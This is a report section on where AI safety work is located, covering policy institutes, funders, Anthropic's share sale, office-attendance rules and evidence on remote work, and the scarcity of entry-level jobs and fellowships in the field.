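### Policy work and government institutes

The non-technical half of the field is distributed differently. Sorting McAleese's second table the same way puts about 30% of its 489 FTEs in the UK and only about 13% in the Bay Area. The largest UK organisation in the table is GovAI, with 40 FTEs. Even if the Leverhulme Centre is counted at only a quarter of its listed staff, as one of its members suggested, the UK's share would still be 27%.

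People who work on policy need to be near the officials they hope to influence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, concludes that staff working on American policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and that those working on EU policy probably have to be in Brussels. Some public jobs also require citizenship or a security clearance, so a Brazilian researcher willing to move to Washington may still be ineligible for them.

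Governments are large employers in a field this small. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models and has its headquarters in London, is the biggest organisation in McAleese's two tables, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. The European AI Office in Brussels, which helps to enforce the EU's AI law, has 50 FTEs in the non-technical table. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has only 10. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose main campus is in Maryland, just outside Washington.

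In May 2024 the British institute also announced plans for an office in San Francisco, to recruit from the Bay Area and work with the labs there, as CoStar News' *British government's AI safety branch plans first US hub in San Francisco* reported. The institute already had DeepMind nearby, but according to the property firm JLL, which CoStar cites, San Francisco had nearly half of all American AI companies.

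Britain also attracts outside money through the institute. Its Alignment Project is a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia committed, over five years, computing power that it valued at $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Both figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that Manifund, itself a small funder, last updated on 1 November.

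### Funders

The same bulletin estimates that 13 main funders will give a total of about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. The eight in this table account for about $1.8 billion of that.

| Funder | Base | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | San Francisco | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | San Francisco | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | London | $200 million | 18 |
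| Macroscopic | Switzerland | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | UK and Sweden | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Remote, with team weeks in the Bay Area | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Berkeley | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | No published base | $40 million | 1 |

Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, make up 67% of the total. Funders based in Europe, including a smaller one in Berlin, make up about 22%.

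These figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because the funders give to one another. Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. Even if a third of it went to causes other than AI, the two San Francisco funders would still have about 60%.

Coefficient may be becoming less dominant. It gave about 72% of the 2025 money in the bulletin and is expected to give 54% in 2026. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient's share was probably well over half, which matters because it doesn't fund some categories of project at all.

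A few donors are behind several of the funds, so the field is less diverse than the number of funds makes it look. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who backed DeepMind, is providing the rest. Both men contribute to Lightcone Commons. Tallinn is Estonian, so some of the money that passes through Californian organisations comes from Europe.

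In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He called it a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. According to Manifund, Coefficient alone has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams, so it probably employs most of the world's AI safety grantmakers. They don't all work at its headquarters, and Hazell has left Coefficient for Astralis, whose staff work remotely from Britain, America and Sweden.

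Hazell says that at Coefficient he regularly saw promising proposals rejected or left waiting because no one had time to assess them. As a grantmaker arguing for more grantmakers, he may be biased, but he was well placed to see the backlog. He also says much of the job is finding founders, introducing people to one another and asking people to write proposals. This puts someone unknown in Nairobi at a disadvantage, because grantmakers can only approach people they have heard of.

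Several large funders are hard to apply to. Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most of the proposals it gets. Longview finds its grants mainly through its own research, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety. All the jobs the foundation was advertising on 1 November were in San Francisco.

Smaller grants are easier to get from anywhere. Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund take open applications, as does the fund in Berlin, which has no geographic focus. BlueDot Impact, the online course provider, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November, an average of about $7,200 each. It decides on its smallest grants in about five days. Some funders restrict applicants by country. The AI data company Mercor, for example, limits its $5 million safety fund to researchers in the US or UK.

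BlueDot began in Britain and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It is building a campus there for more than 200 people, though it had only about 20 staff of its own. In September it took over Coefficient's programme of grants for people changing career. BlueDot teaches online to students all over the world, so it had less reason than most organisations to care where it was based. Its move is therefore fairly strong evidence that San Francisco attracts organisations in this field.

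### What Anthropic's flotation may add

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 could lead to much more funding than these sums. In *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) describes commitments by Anthropic and its staff worth about $144 billion at the closing share price on 23 November.

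Roughly half of this, about $74 billion, is in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares. The rest is shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching donations, which are three times the pledge for longer-serving staff. About half of Anthropic's employees take part. Separately, the seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

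Very little of this money can move yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them tax relief immediately but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. The Public Benefit Fund has not announced when it will start making grants. All the figures depend on a share price that moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading.

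Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities in global health and animal welfare that also hope for a share. He cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving for all causes. If just 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.4 billion, more than three-quarters of what Manifund's 13 funders together expected to give in 2026.

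Many of the new donors will live in the Bay Area, because most of Anthropic's staff probably do. They can give elsewhere, and to causes other than AI safety. Coefficient, for example, is now donating its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. But people who have just become rich need advice on where to give, and the established advisers are in the cities where the field is already concentrated. Longview is in London, and in October Coefficient appointed a new head of its growing advisory practice.

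One early gift, the $50 million Anthropic pledged in November, is restricted to non-profits in the Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a San Francisco charity called GLIDE and a toy programme run by the city's firefighters.

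## Why do AI employers want people in the office, and does the evidence support them?

Most leading AI labs and AI safety organisations want staff in an office for part of every week, commonly three days. The usual explanation is that people collaborate better in person. Research on remote work partly supports this. Colleagues seem to benefit from meeting often, especially when some are new, but there is little evidence that five days a week is better than three. Some jobs also involve secrets or security clearance, and employers may require those jobs to be done in a particular place even if people could do them well from home.

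### What the labs ask for

Among the big labs that publish a number, Anthropic asks for the least. It expects all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time, though some roles may require more, according to its September job advert *Applied AI, Research Engineer* (2026). That is about five working days a month, so in principle somebody could live in Edinburgh and take the train to London for one week in four. Individual teams can be stricter. Anthropic labelled the September job "On-Site", and in *Product Marketing Lead, Agents*, online in January 2026, it asked for at least two days a week in San Francisco, with some leeway for a new hire who was still moving. Applicants therefore have to ask the team what it expects.

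OpenAI usually requires staff to be in the office three days a week. In June 2026, it advertised a San Francisco vacancy, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, for which it offered help with relocation but was also open to "exceptional remote candidates who can operate independently". Its August advertisement for a research programme manager included the three-day rule without that exception.

Google DeepMind is vaguer about attendance. In June 2026 its job listing *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning* named London as the location but gave no attendance rule. A year earlier the company had described its working model as a flexible mix of office and remote work, again without giving a number. Google, its parent company, has been getting stricter. It lets employees work from anywhere for up to four weeks a year, but Fortune (2025) reported in October that a single day away would now use up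 a whole week of the allowance, so someone who takes the days one at a time now gets four a year instead of 20. According to Fortune, Google expects most employees in the office three days a week, which is probably the safest assumption for a DeepMind job too.

Meta has also required three days a week in the office since 2023 (Fortune, 2025). Its Instagram division ordered American staff back for five days a week from February 2026, but the order did not cover the rest of Meta (Shibu, 2025, *Instagram Announces One of the Strictest Return-to-Office Policies in Tech*). The three-day rule is therefore the better guide to what Meta requires of its AI teams.

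xAI has been the strictest. In a February 2026 listing that Inference Jobs copied, the company said its engineers usually worked from the office five days a week, with days at home when required, and that it expected candidates to live near Palo Alto or move there. By July the company had a new name, and SpaceXAI's *Careers* gave no number of days, only a general priority for in-person work, and listed offices in Seattle, Tennessee and London as well as Palo Alto.

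### What the safety organisations ask for

Safety organisations are no more relaxed about office attendance than the labs, and several are stricter than Anthropic. METR, the model-testing group, has its technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week. But in a general form for prospective applicants, METR (2026) said that remote work was "not a complete dealbreaker" for technical roles. It expected to consider operations staff only if they could relocate. Some administrative work, such as running the office, has to be done in person. According to METR's *Careers*, the hiring process may also include a paid in-person trial of about two days.

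Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, has most of its staff in London or San Francisco. *Careers at Apollo* says staff work in person by default but can choose when to work from home. Apollo provides lunch and dinner, including at weekends. METR also provides two meals a day and has an office gym, so both organisations evidently hope staff will spend long hours in the office.

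The Alignment Research Center (ARC) prefers people to work full-time from its Berkeley office but will discuss remote or part-time arrangements in some circumstances. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, made no such offer in *Research Scientist*, its advert for a full-time, on-site job that it has since filled.

The position at Redwood Research, a Berkeley group that works on the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, is less clear. In an old, undated listing, it expected staff to work on-site. Its careers page had no attendance rule in November 2026, but that doesn't make the jobs remote. In May, the *Redwood Research* entry on the job board of the charity 80,000 Hours gave the location of the open roles as the US West Coast.

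Britain's AI Security Institute asks staff to work in London three days a week. Its listing for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, also required candidates to be based in the UK. The institute lets some staff use government offices in other British cities, such as Edinburgh, Cardiff and Darlington, and allows occasional remote work abroad.

### The case for working together

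Andy Jones, one of Anthropic's early engineers, wrote of the company's 25% in-office minimum, "It certainly loses us some talent." Anthropic's technical staff numbered a few dozen at the time. Jones said the cultural benefits had seemed worth it so far, though that might change. Anthropic slightly preferred people who could be in San Francisco full-time, but a candidate's promise could easily outweigh that preference. The company has since grown to thousands of people and still has the same minimum.

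Jones also thought that most of the friction with remote colleagues came from time zone differences, and suggested that Anthropic might do better to require a similar time zone than time in the office. Such a rule would let people work from many more places than an office rule does. Lagos is never more than an hour from London time, and Mexico City is within two hours of San Francisco. The rule would not help an applicant in Bangalore who wants to work with a Californian team.

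Other employers mostly cite speed and invention. Google told reporters that in-person collaboration was important to how it innovates and solves complex problems, according to ITPro's *Google tells some remote workers to return to the office*. SpaceXAI says in-person collaboration suits fast-paced projects, and Apollo says it collaborates best in person. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, thinks people are more creative together. These statements describe the speakers' own experience and include no figures.

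AI employers have a plausible reason to want people in the office. Once a team has settled what to build, its members can divide the work and do their parts at home. But research plans often change within days because of a surprising result, and it's quicker to ask a nearby colleague about it than to arrange a call. People also ask small questions in person that they wouldn't schedule a meeting for.

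Anthropic makes a related argument about scale, telling applicants that the most important AI research will be "big science", that it works as one team on a few large projects, and that it holds frequent research discussions. But big science can be done from many places. Thousands of physicists at universities in dozens of countries work on the same experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They have to divide the analysis carefully and write a lot down, which a company in a hurry may not want to do.

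Some skills are hard to write down. Jones said that several engineers in AI safety had seriously tried to define great software engineering and failed, because so much of it was tacit. A newcomer can pick up some of that by watching a good engineer decide which errors to ignore. This is a reason to sit near particular people, so it doesn't justify going to an office they rarely visit.

In Berkeley, people who work in an office may benefit from contact with staff at other organisations. ARC shares its office with METR and Redwood, and tells applicants that this makes the office lively even though ARC's own team is small. Its researchers can hear about METR's latest findings over lunch. A remote member of ARC would miss those conversations as well as the ones with ARC's own staff, which may matter more to an organisation with a handful of researchers than to a large company like Google.

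Some critics suspect that companies use office mandates to make people resign, and Fortune also points to the pressure to fill expensive empty floors. Neither explanation fits the leading AI labs well, because Anthropic has been hiring rapidly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have leased far more London office space than their current staff there could fill. Such suspicions are more reasonable for an older technology company that wants to shrink.

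### Security, clearance and tax

Other reasons have nothing to do with collaboration, and most of them apply only to certain jobs.

A lab has to protect its model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, because anyone who copies them has in effect stolen the model. It also has to protect research secrets, which a visitor could read off a screen in a shared flat. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing how many people can reach them. A lab can do most of that without requiring its staff to work in an office. At the highest levels of security, it may want some work done only in a guarded room, but that would apply to a few people.

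OpenAI's practice suggests that security doesn't rule out remote work, even on its models. It warns applicants that the work involves secure systems and confidential information, but the alignment job it opened to exceptional remote candidates included hands-on model training. It may not allow remote work for staff who can copy the model weights.

Government clearance is a harder barrier. The AI Security Institute's biology job required Security Check clearance, which normally requires having lived in the UK for the past five years, and Developed Vetting, a deeper investigation that typically requires around ten years' residence. A biologist who moved to London in 2024 would probably not qualify until the 2030s. Most of the institute's jobs don't need clearance this high. Everyone goes through basic checks, and the institute strongly prefers people who would be eligible for a counter-terrorist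 check.

Security clearance restricts who can be hired more than where they work. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in 2026 that required eligibility for Developed Vetting. The institute's general minimum was only four days a month in its London office, though some roles need more. Cleared staff may have to read classified papers in a secure building, but they can do their other work elsewhere.

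Tax and employment law affect anyone who works from another country. An American charity that hires one researcher in Kenya may have to register there, run a payroll and follow Kenyan rules on dismissal. Depending on what the researcher does, it may also owe tax on some of its income. The charity can pay an employer of record, a firm that legally employs the person on its behalf, to handle most of this at a fairly predictable cost. These legal obligations are a weaker reason for Google to refuse remote work abroad than for a charity with five staff, because Google already has legal entities all over the world.

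That leaves collaboration as the main reason for a general attendance rule, since employers could handle secrecy and clearance job by job. It is also the reason researchers have studied most.

### Sitting near teammates

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) is the study closest to the work of an AI lab. It follows software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024 and measures the comments they wrote on one another's code. At most software companies, a colleague reviews each change before it goes into the product, and a good review both catches mistakes and teaches the person who wrote the change.

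Comparing people who like the office with people who avoid it would prove little, because they differ in other ways. The company's main engineering campus helped avoid this problem because it had two buildings, several blocks apart. Emanuel and colleagues explained in an earlier version of the paper that a new engineer's building depended largely on which desks were free. As a result, some teams sat together and others were split between the buildings.

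When the offices closed in 2020, the teams that had sat together lost a lot of contact. The split teams lost less, since many of them had already been meeting online. Orders to return in 2022 and 2023 brought the co-located teams back together and again changed less for the split teams. The economists compared how the two kinds of team changed each time. This removes the effects of anything that affected both kinds equally, including much of the disruption of the pandemic.

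Emanuel and colleagues found that sitting near teammates increased feedback by 18.3% and improved code quality. The gains went mainly to younger engineers and those who had recently joined. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, presumably because they spent time helping them. An employer that looked only at short-term output could conclude that its experienced engineers should stay at home, and find in a few years that it had trained too few people to replace them.

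In the 2023 version of the study, Emanuel and colleagues also looked at pay and found that working near coworkers meant smaller pay rises in the short run but larger ones later. This trade-off was sharper for women, who both gave and received more mentoring when they worked near their coworkers.

They also found that, before the pandemic, having just one distant teammate reduced feedback among those who sat together. A single engineer in the other building could move the whole team's daily meeting online. This is the best argument I know of for refusing individual exceptions, because a remote hire also affects colleagues who didn't ask to work remotely.

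The findings apply well to engineering at AI labs, where engineers also review one another's code and newcomers have plenty to learn. They apply less well to research, because comments on code are a poor measure of whether a team chose the right experiment. The study also covered only one company.

### A trial of hybrid work

The strongest evidence on attendance rules comes from a randomised trial in China, reported in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024). The trial covered 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance at the travel company Trip.com. For six months in 2021 and 2022, the company let those with odd-numbered birthdays work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays. The others came in all five days.

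The hybrid group was a third less likely to quit. Their performance reviews over the next two years and their chances of promotion were no worse, and the engineers among them wrote about as much code. Managers had expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6% on average, but after the trial they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

The trial assigned staff to groups by birthday, so existing differences between the groups probably don't explain the result. But Trip.com is an established business, and a frontier lab may depend more on unplanned conversation. The hybrid staff also came into the office on the same three days each week, so the trial is not evidence for letting people work from another country.

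### New ideas and distant colleagues

Employers who argue that office work helps creativity have some experimental support. Brucks and Levav (2022), in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, put 602 people into pairs and asked them to think of uses for a product, either in the same room or over video. The video pairs came up with fewer ideas but were no worse at picking the best one. A similar experiment with about 1,500 engineers in five countries also found fewer ideas over video. This is good evidence for brainstorming in person, but little evidence about the rest of the week, when a researcher may be writing code or reading alone.

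Results from ordinary workplaces are more mixed. In *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (2024), Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth studied suggestions from more than 48,000 employees of an Indian technology company. When everyone worked from home, the number of suggestions stayed about the same but their quality fell. Under hybrid work, employees submitted fewer suggestions, particularly in teams that didn't coordinate their office days. The company did not assign these periods at random, so other changes may have contributed.

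*Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analysed a much larger body of work, 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century, and compared teams in one city with teams spread over several. It used citations to identify breakthroughs, counting a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Distant teams were less likely to produce disruptive work. Their members tended to share the technical tasks, while members of local teams were more likely to conceive the ideas together.

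This finding comes closest to what the labs say about unsettled research, but it is observational. People may choose a distant co-author because they need a specialist for a well-defined task, in which case the distance didn't make the paper less original. Much of the data predates cheap video calls, and academic co-authors may speak once a fortnight, whereas remote employees of one company can talk all day. Disruption is also not the same as value, since much progress in AI has come from making known methods work at a larger scale.

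Remote work also seems to weaken links between teams. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang et al., 2022) examined the emails, calls, messages and calendars of 61,182 US Microsoft employees in the months before and after the company's offices closed in 2020. Some had worked remotely all along, which let the researchers separate the effect of remote work from other effects of the pandemic. Company-wide remote work cut the share of time employees spent collaborating across groups by about a quarter. Employees also spent less time in live conversation and sent more messages.

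Microsoft's staff are quite similar to a lab's, but the study covers only the first few months of a sudden change, and it measures communication rather than results. Teams that plan to be remote may do better. The problem also exists between offices. Anthropic and OpenAI both have researchers in San Francisco and London, where the time difference is eight hours for most of the year. A London researcher whose teammates are in California works remotely from them even when in the office every day, and their meetings will certainly move online, since a few city blocks were enough to cause that.

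### Losing people

There is some evidence for Jones's remark about lost talent, but the loss is hard to measure because people who never apply leave no record. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* (Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright, 2024) uses employment histories to track people who leave. After office mandates at Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX, senior employees made up a smaller share of the workforce. The fall was largest at SpaceX, the only one of the three that ordered people back full-time. Three companies are a small sample, and people had other reasons to leave SpaceX. Still, the finding fits the Trip.com result, and it matters because newcomers need senior people around them.

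### Would AI tools change the answer?

AI tools could replace some of what a nearby colleague provides. In an experiment reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025), 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. The experiment did not compare home with the office, and the tasks were short, so it can't show that a remote researcher with good tools would learn as much as one sitting beside an expert.

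The data on the American engineers end in 2024, before AI agents could do much of a programmer's job. A junior engineer can now get comments on code from an agent within seconds, which may make the missing 18.3% matter less. But if agents write the code, people spend more of their time deciding what is worth trying, the part of research where the case for meeting in person is strongest. Apollo expects its staff to use coding agents daily and still defaults to working in person. A trial that gave the same agents to office and remote teams would be more informative than Apollo's preference.

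### Which policy does the evidence support?

The evidence is weakest for requiring five days a week in the office. The American engineers benefited from sitting near their teammates, but the study doesn't show that they needed to sit together every day, and Trip.com gained nothing measurable from the two extra office days. An employer could reasonably ask for full attendance in a newcomer's first months if experienced colleagues come in too. For everyone else, a rule like xAI's needs a reason specific to the job, such as equipment or classified material.

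The evidence best supports hybrid work, especially if teammates choose the same days. Two colleagues who each come in three days out of five, chosen independently, will overlap on about seven of the 20 working days in a month, compared with 12 if they coordinate. Under Anthropic's 25% minimum, they would overlap on only one or two days by chance, but on five if they came in the same week. A lower requirement with shared days could therefore give people nearly as much time together as a higher one where they choose their days independently, and would be much easier for somebody who lives far away.

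None of these studies tested periodic meetings, where people work remotely and gather for perhaps a week every month or quarter, so this arrangement is harder to judge. It would let people brainstorm in person, in line with the findings on brainstorming, and could restore some of the kinds of links between groups that weakened at Microsoft. It would help less with a junior engineer's need for several small corrections a day. An experienced researcher with a well-defined project and a time zone close to that of colleagues probably loses little by working this way, and OpenAI makes an exception for similar cases. Newcomers have the most to lose, and they would also need a mentor with time to spare.

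## Why are first jobs in AI safety few, and why are so few of them remote?

AI safety organisations have trouble filling jobs and newcomers have trouble getting them, largely because experienced people are scarce. Newcomers take up experienced colleagues' time before they start saving them any, and most organisations have little to spare. Working remotely makes it harder for newcomers to get help and to show an employer that they are worth helping.

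### Who will supervise them?

MATS, the Berkeley training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so an organisation may have money for more staff and still be unable to take on beginners. It therefore looks for people who need little help, usually those who have done the work before.

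A senior researcher who gives half a day a week to each of four juniors loses two days a week of research. The juniors may make up for this within a year or two, but a small organisation trying to keep up with new models may not want to wait.

MATS has about 100 mentors for the 120 or so fellows in each cohort, but a manager at a lab can have many more people to supervise. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people each, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A manager who spent an entire 40-hour week on 18 people would have just over two hours for each. Kidd therefore thinks the main question is whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others.

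Hiring mistakes are also serious because supervision is scarce. MATS's interviewees said they were most persuaded by having worked with a candidate, or by a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. This counted for more than degrees, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were little help because, as one complaint put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

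MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its fellowship supplies exactly the references that employers want. But its own records do suggest that written applications are a poor guide. MATS (2026) compared what applicants had submitted with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. (Mentors only rated people who had been admitted, which makes any such link look weaker than it would among all applicants.)

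References from AI safety organisations improved applicants' chances of admission more than any other type of reference. But they were only modestly related to mentors' later ratings, and most of that link disappeared after controlling for other information about the applicant. Some of the advantage of being known to people at these organisations may therefore be undeserved.

Supervision is only part of the reason there are so few jobs. MATS found that some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't get the posts approved internally. The labs also fill many of the jobs applying safety research to products with their own engineers, who already know the company's code, which outsiders can't learn on a course.

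### Why it helps to be in the building

MATS's report on the interviews doesn't discuss remote work, but its argument has fairly clear implications for it. If supervisors' time is an organisation's scarcest resource, the organisation will want them to spend it where it does the most good, which, judging by the study of American software engineers, means sitting near newcomers.

The reliance on personal references also favours people in the hubs, because most of the trusted referees work there. Astra, a Berkeley fellowship run by the research centre Constellation, asks applicants for at least two references. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* encourages them to include somebody from the centre's network. A student in Nairobi could get such a reference by working online with a Berkeley researcher, but a student working in the same building could get one more easily through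 informal contact.

ARENA, a five-week course in the engineering side of AI safety, is a small example. It takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several safety organisations share. ARENA (2026) reported that two of the 26 participants in its May and June 2026 course had entered hiring processes as a direct result of being there. Participants often said that they learnt most about the field over shared lunches and dinners.

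Remote supervision is still possible. A researcher can read a distant student's code and discuss results every week, and after a few months will know quite well whether the student is any good. MATS's interviewees suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as independence, speed and research taste (the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing). This could help remote candidates in particular, because a written evaluation from a known researcher would be as useful to an employer in London as to one in Berkeley.

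### What the job adverts show

Counts of vacancies fit the interviews, though they are small or come from sources with a commercial interest. The most direct count, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), covers 69 openings taken from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% (about 32 jobs) had explicitly senior titles such as "director" or "principal".

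The snapshot counted a job as open to beginners if the title contained a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the advert set a minimum of two years' experience or less. About half the openings had neither a beginner's marker nor a senior title, and only 11 of the 69 stated a minimum, with a median of four years. A "research engineer" job with no stated minimum might well go to a strong graduate, so 6% probably underestimates the share of jobs a beginner could get. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that the situation is worse than its figures suggest, because organisations fill many senior jobs without advertising them. But counting those jobs would lower the share open to beginners without reducing the number.

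The snapshot is a small sample of eight organisations on one day, and it covers only employers whose vacancies can be collected automatically. It counted Anthropic's vacancies separately because most are not safety jobs, but nearly the same share of them were open to beginners.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), an older and broader source, gives a less bleak picture. It covers two years of adverts on the organisation's job board, up to early 2025. Jobs for people with one to four years' experience, and for those with five to nine, were the most common and had grown the most. Entry-level and senior jobs were scarce, though 80,000 Hours said employers often don't advertise senior roles. The two sources partly disagree because they define junior jobs differently. 80,000 Hours would call somebody with three years' experience junior, but a job that asked for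 three years wouldn't count as open to beginners in the snapshot. Together, the sources suggest that getting the first year or two of experience is the hardest part.

Neither source reports how many entry-level jobs are remote. The closest figures cover AI start-ups in general and come from a commercial job board, which benefits when graduates read its articles. Fast AI Startup Jobs' *Entry-Level AI Startup Jobs in August 2026* (2026) found that 325 of the 28,414 openings it tracked had an entry-level title. Of those, 17 (5.2%) were remote, compared with 13.0% of all openings. About four-fifths of the entry-level openings were internships, leaving 70 other jobs across 1,824 companies. A quarter of the 325 were in San Francisco, San Jose or Palo Alto.

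The job board says few entry-level jobs are remote because companies hire juniors where somebody can watch them work and correct them. The same argument appears in the MATS interviews, but the board didn't test it. If entry-level jobs had been remote as often as other jobs, about 42 of them would have been remote instead of 17, a gap too large to be chance. But the gap could have another cause, because six of the twelve companies recruiting the most juniors made physical products such as chips, batteries, robots or weapons, which have to be built on site.

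The share of jobs that are remote varies by type of company, from 38.8% in cybersecurity to 0.9% in defence and aerospace, according to a companion article, Fast AI Startup Jobs' *Only 13% of AI Startup Jobs Are Remote. Here's Where They Hide* (2026). At companies working on language models and generative AI, it was 6.2% for all experience levels combined, barely more than the figure for entry-level jobs across all start-ups. Experienced people therefore also have few remote jobs to apply for in the part of the industry closest to the frontier labs. The job board counted hybrid jobs as office jobs, so these figures cover only jobs that someone could do from another city.

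### Fellowships

The usual way into AI safety research is a fellowship, a paid programme of a few months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. The fellow gets experience and may produce a paper. Fellowships are the usual route because employers want to see people work before hiring them, and a fellowship gives the mentor, or the mentor's employer, a few months to do so.

MATS (2026), the largest of these programmes, preferred fellows in its winter 2027 cohort to come to Berkeley or London, but would consider remote participation case by case for exceptional candidates. Its terms for summer 2026 had been slightly more flexible, offering remote places if the mentor agreed. The table compares the winter terms with those of Astra and of ARENA's October course (ARENA, 2026), which is shorter and pays no stipend.

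| | MATS | Astra | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Berkeley or London | Berkeley, with a second base in London for fellows living in the UK | London |
| Length | 12 weeks | September 2026 to February 2027 | 4 to 5 weeks |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,400 a month | None, but ARENA covers travel, housing and food |
| Remote places | Exceptional candidates | "In rare cases" | In person only |
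| Reported outcome | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety | 6 of 26 had full-time jobs arranged, all before the course began |

Anthropic's own fellowship is more flexible about location. It offers desks in Berkeley and London and also accepts remote fellows, but only in the US, UK or Canada, and it asks how often they could come in. Constellation handles the applications and runs the Berkeley workspace, which is in the same building as Astra.

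All of these are hard to get into. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Automated scoring removed most of those who did not get past the early stages, and 804 applicants reached the mentors, who ranked 189 of them. Applicants could choose several subjects. Of those who included experimental research, 6.4% received offers, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy. ARENA's summer course had 571 applicants for about 30 places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3%.

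The odds for a persistent applicant are better than that, because most programmes run repeatedly and people can apply to several. Somebody with an independent 5% chance at each of five fellowships would have a 23% chance of getting at least one. The chances aren't really independent, though, because one programme's reasons for rejecting somebody often apply at the next. The number of places has also grown. Pivotal, another London fellowship, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and a commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guesses that the standard for the last person admitted has stayed about the same.

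*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found that many fellowships don't fill all their places. This may be because mentors, like employers, would rather leave a place empty than supervise someone they have doubts about.

Fellowships are often not for beginners either. According to Kidd, the median MATS fellow is 27 and about 15% already have a PhD, though a fifth have not finished a first degree. Twelve of the 26 people who completed ARENA's summer course had a doctorate or were studying for one, and eight had already done some AI safety work. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme. In MATS's 2024 write-up of an earlier round of interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues explained that ten weeks was too short to train a researcher from scratch, so picking people who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable.

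This makes the outcomes in the table hard to interpret. A programme that admits one in eighteen applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing, and the six from ARENA had found their jobs before they arrived. Former fellows think the programmes help. In a survey of 123 people that MATS (2026) analysed, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The last three all make someone more credible to an employer, and together they were mentioned more than twice as often as skills. People who were doing well were probably the most likely to respond.

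Fellowships help people who want to do research more than people who want to run organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes operations jobs that attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Most fellowships select for research skill, so good administrators have few ways to acquire the same credentials and depend even more on personal connections.

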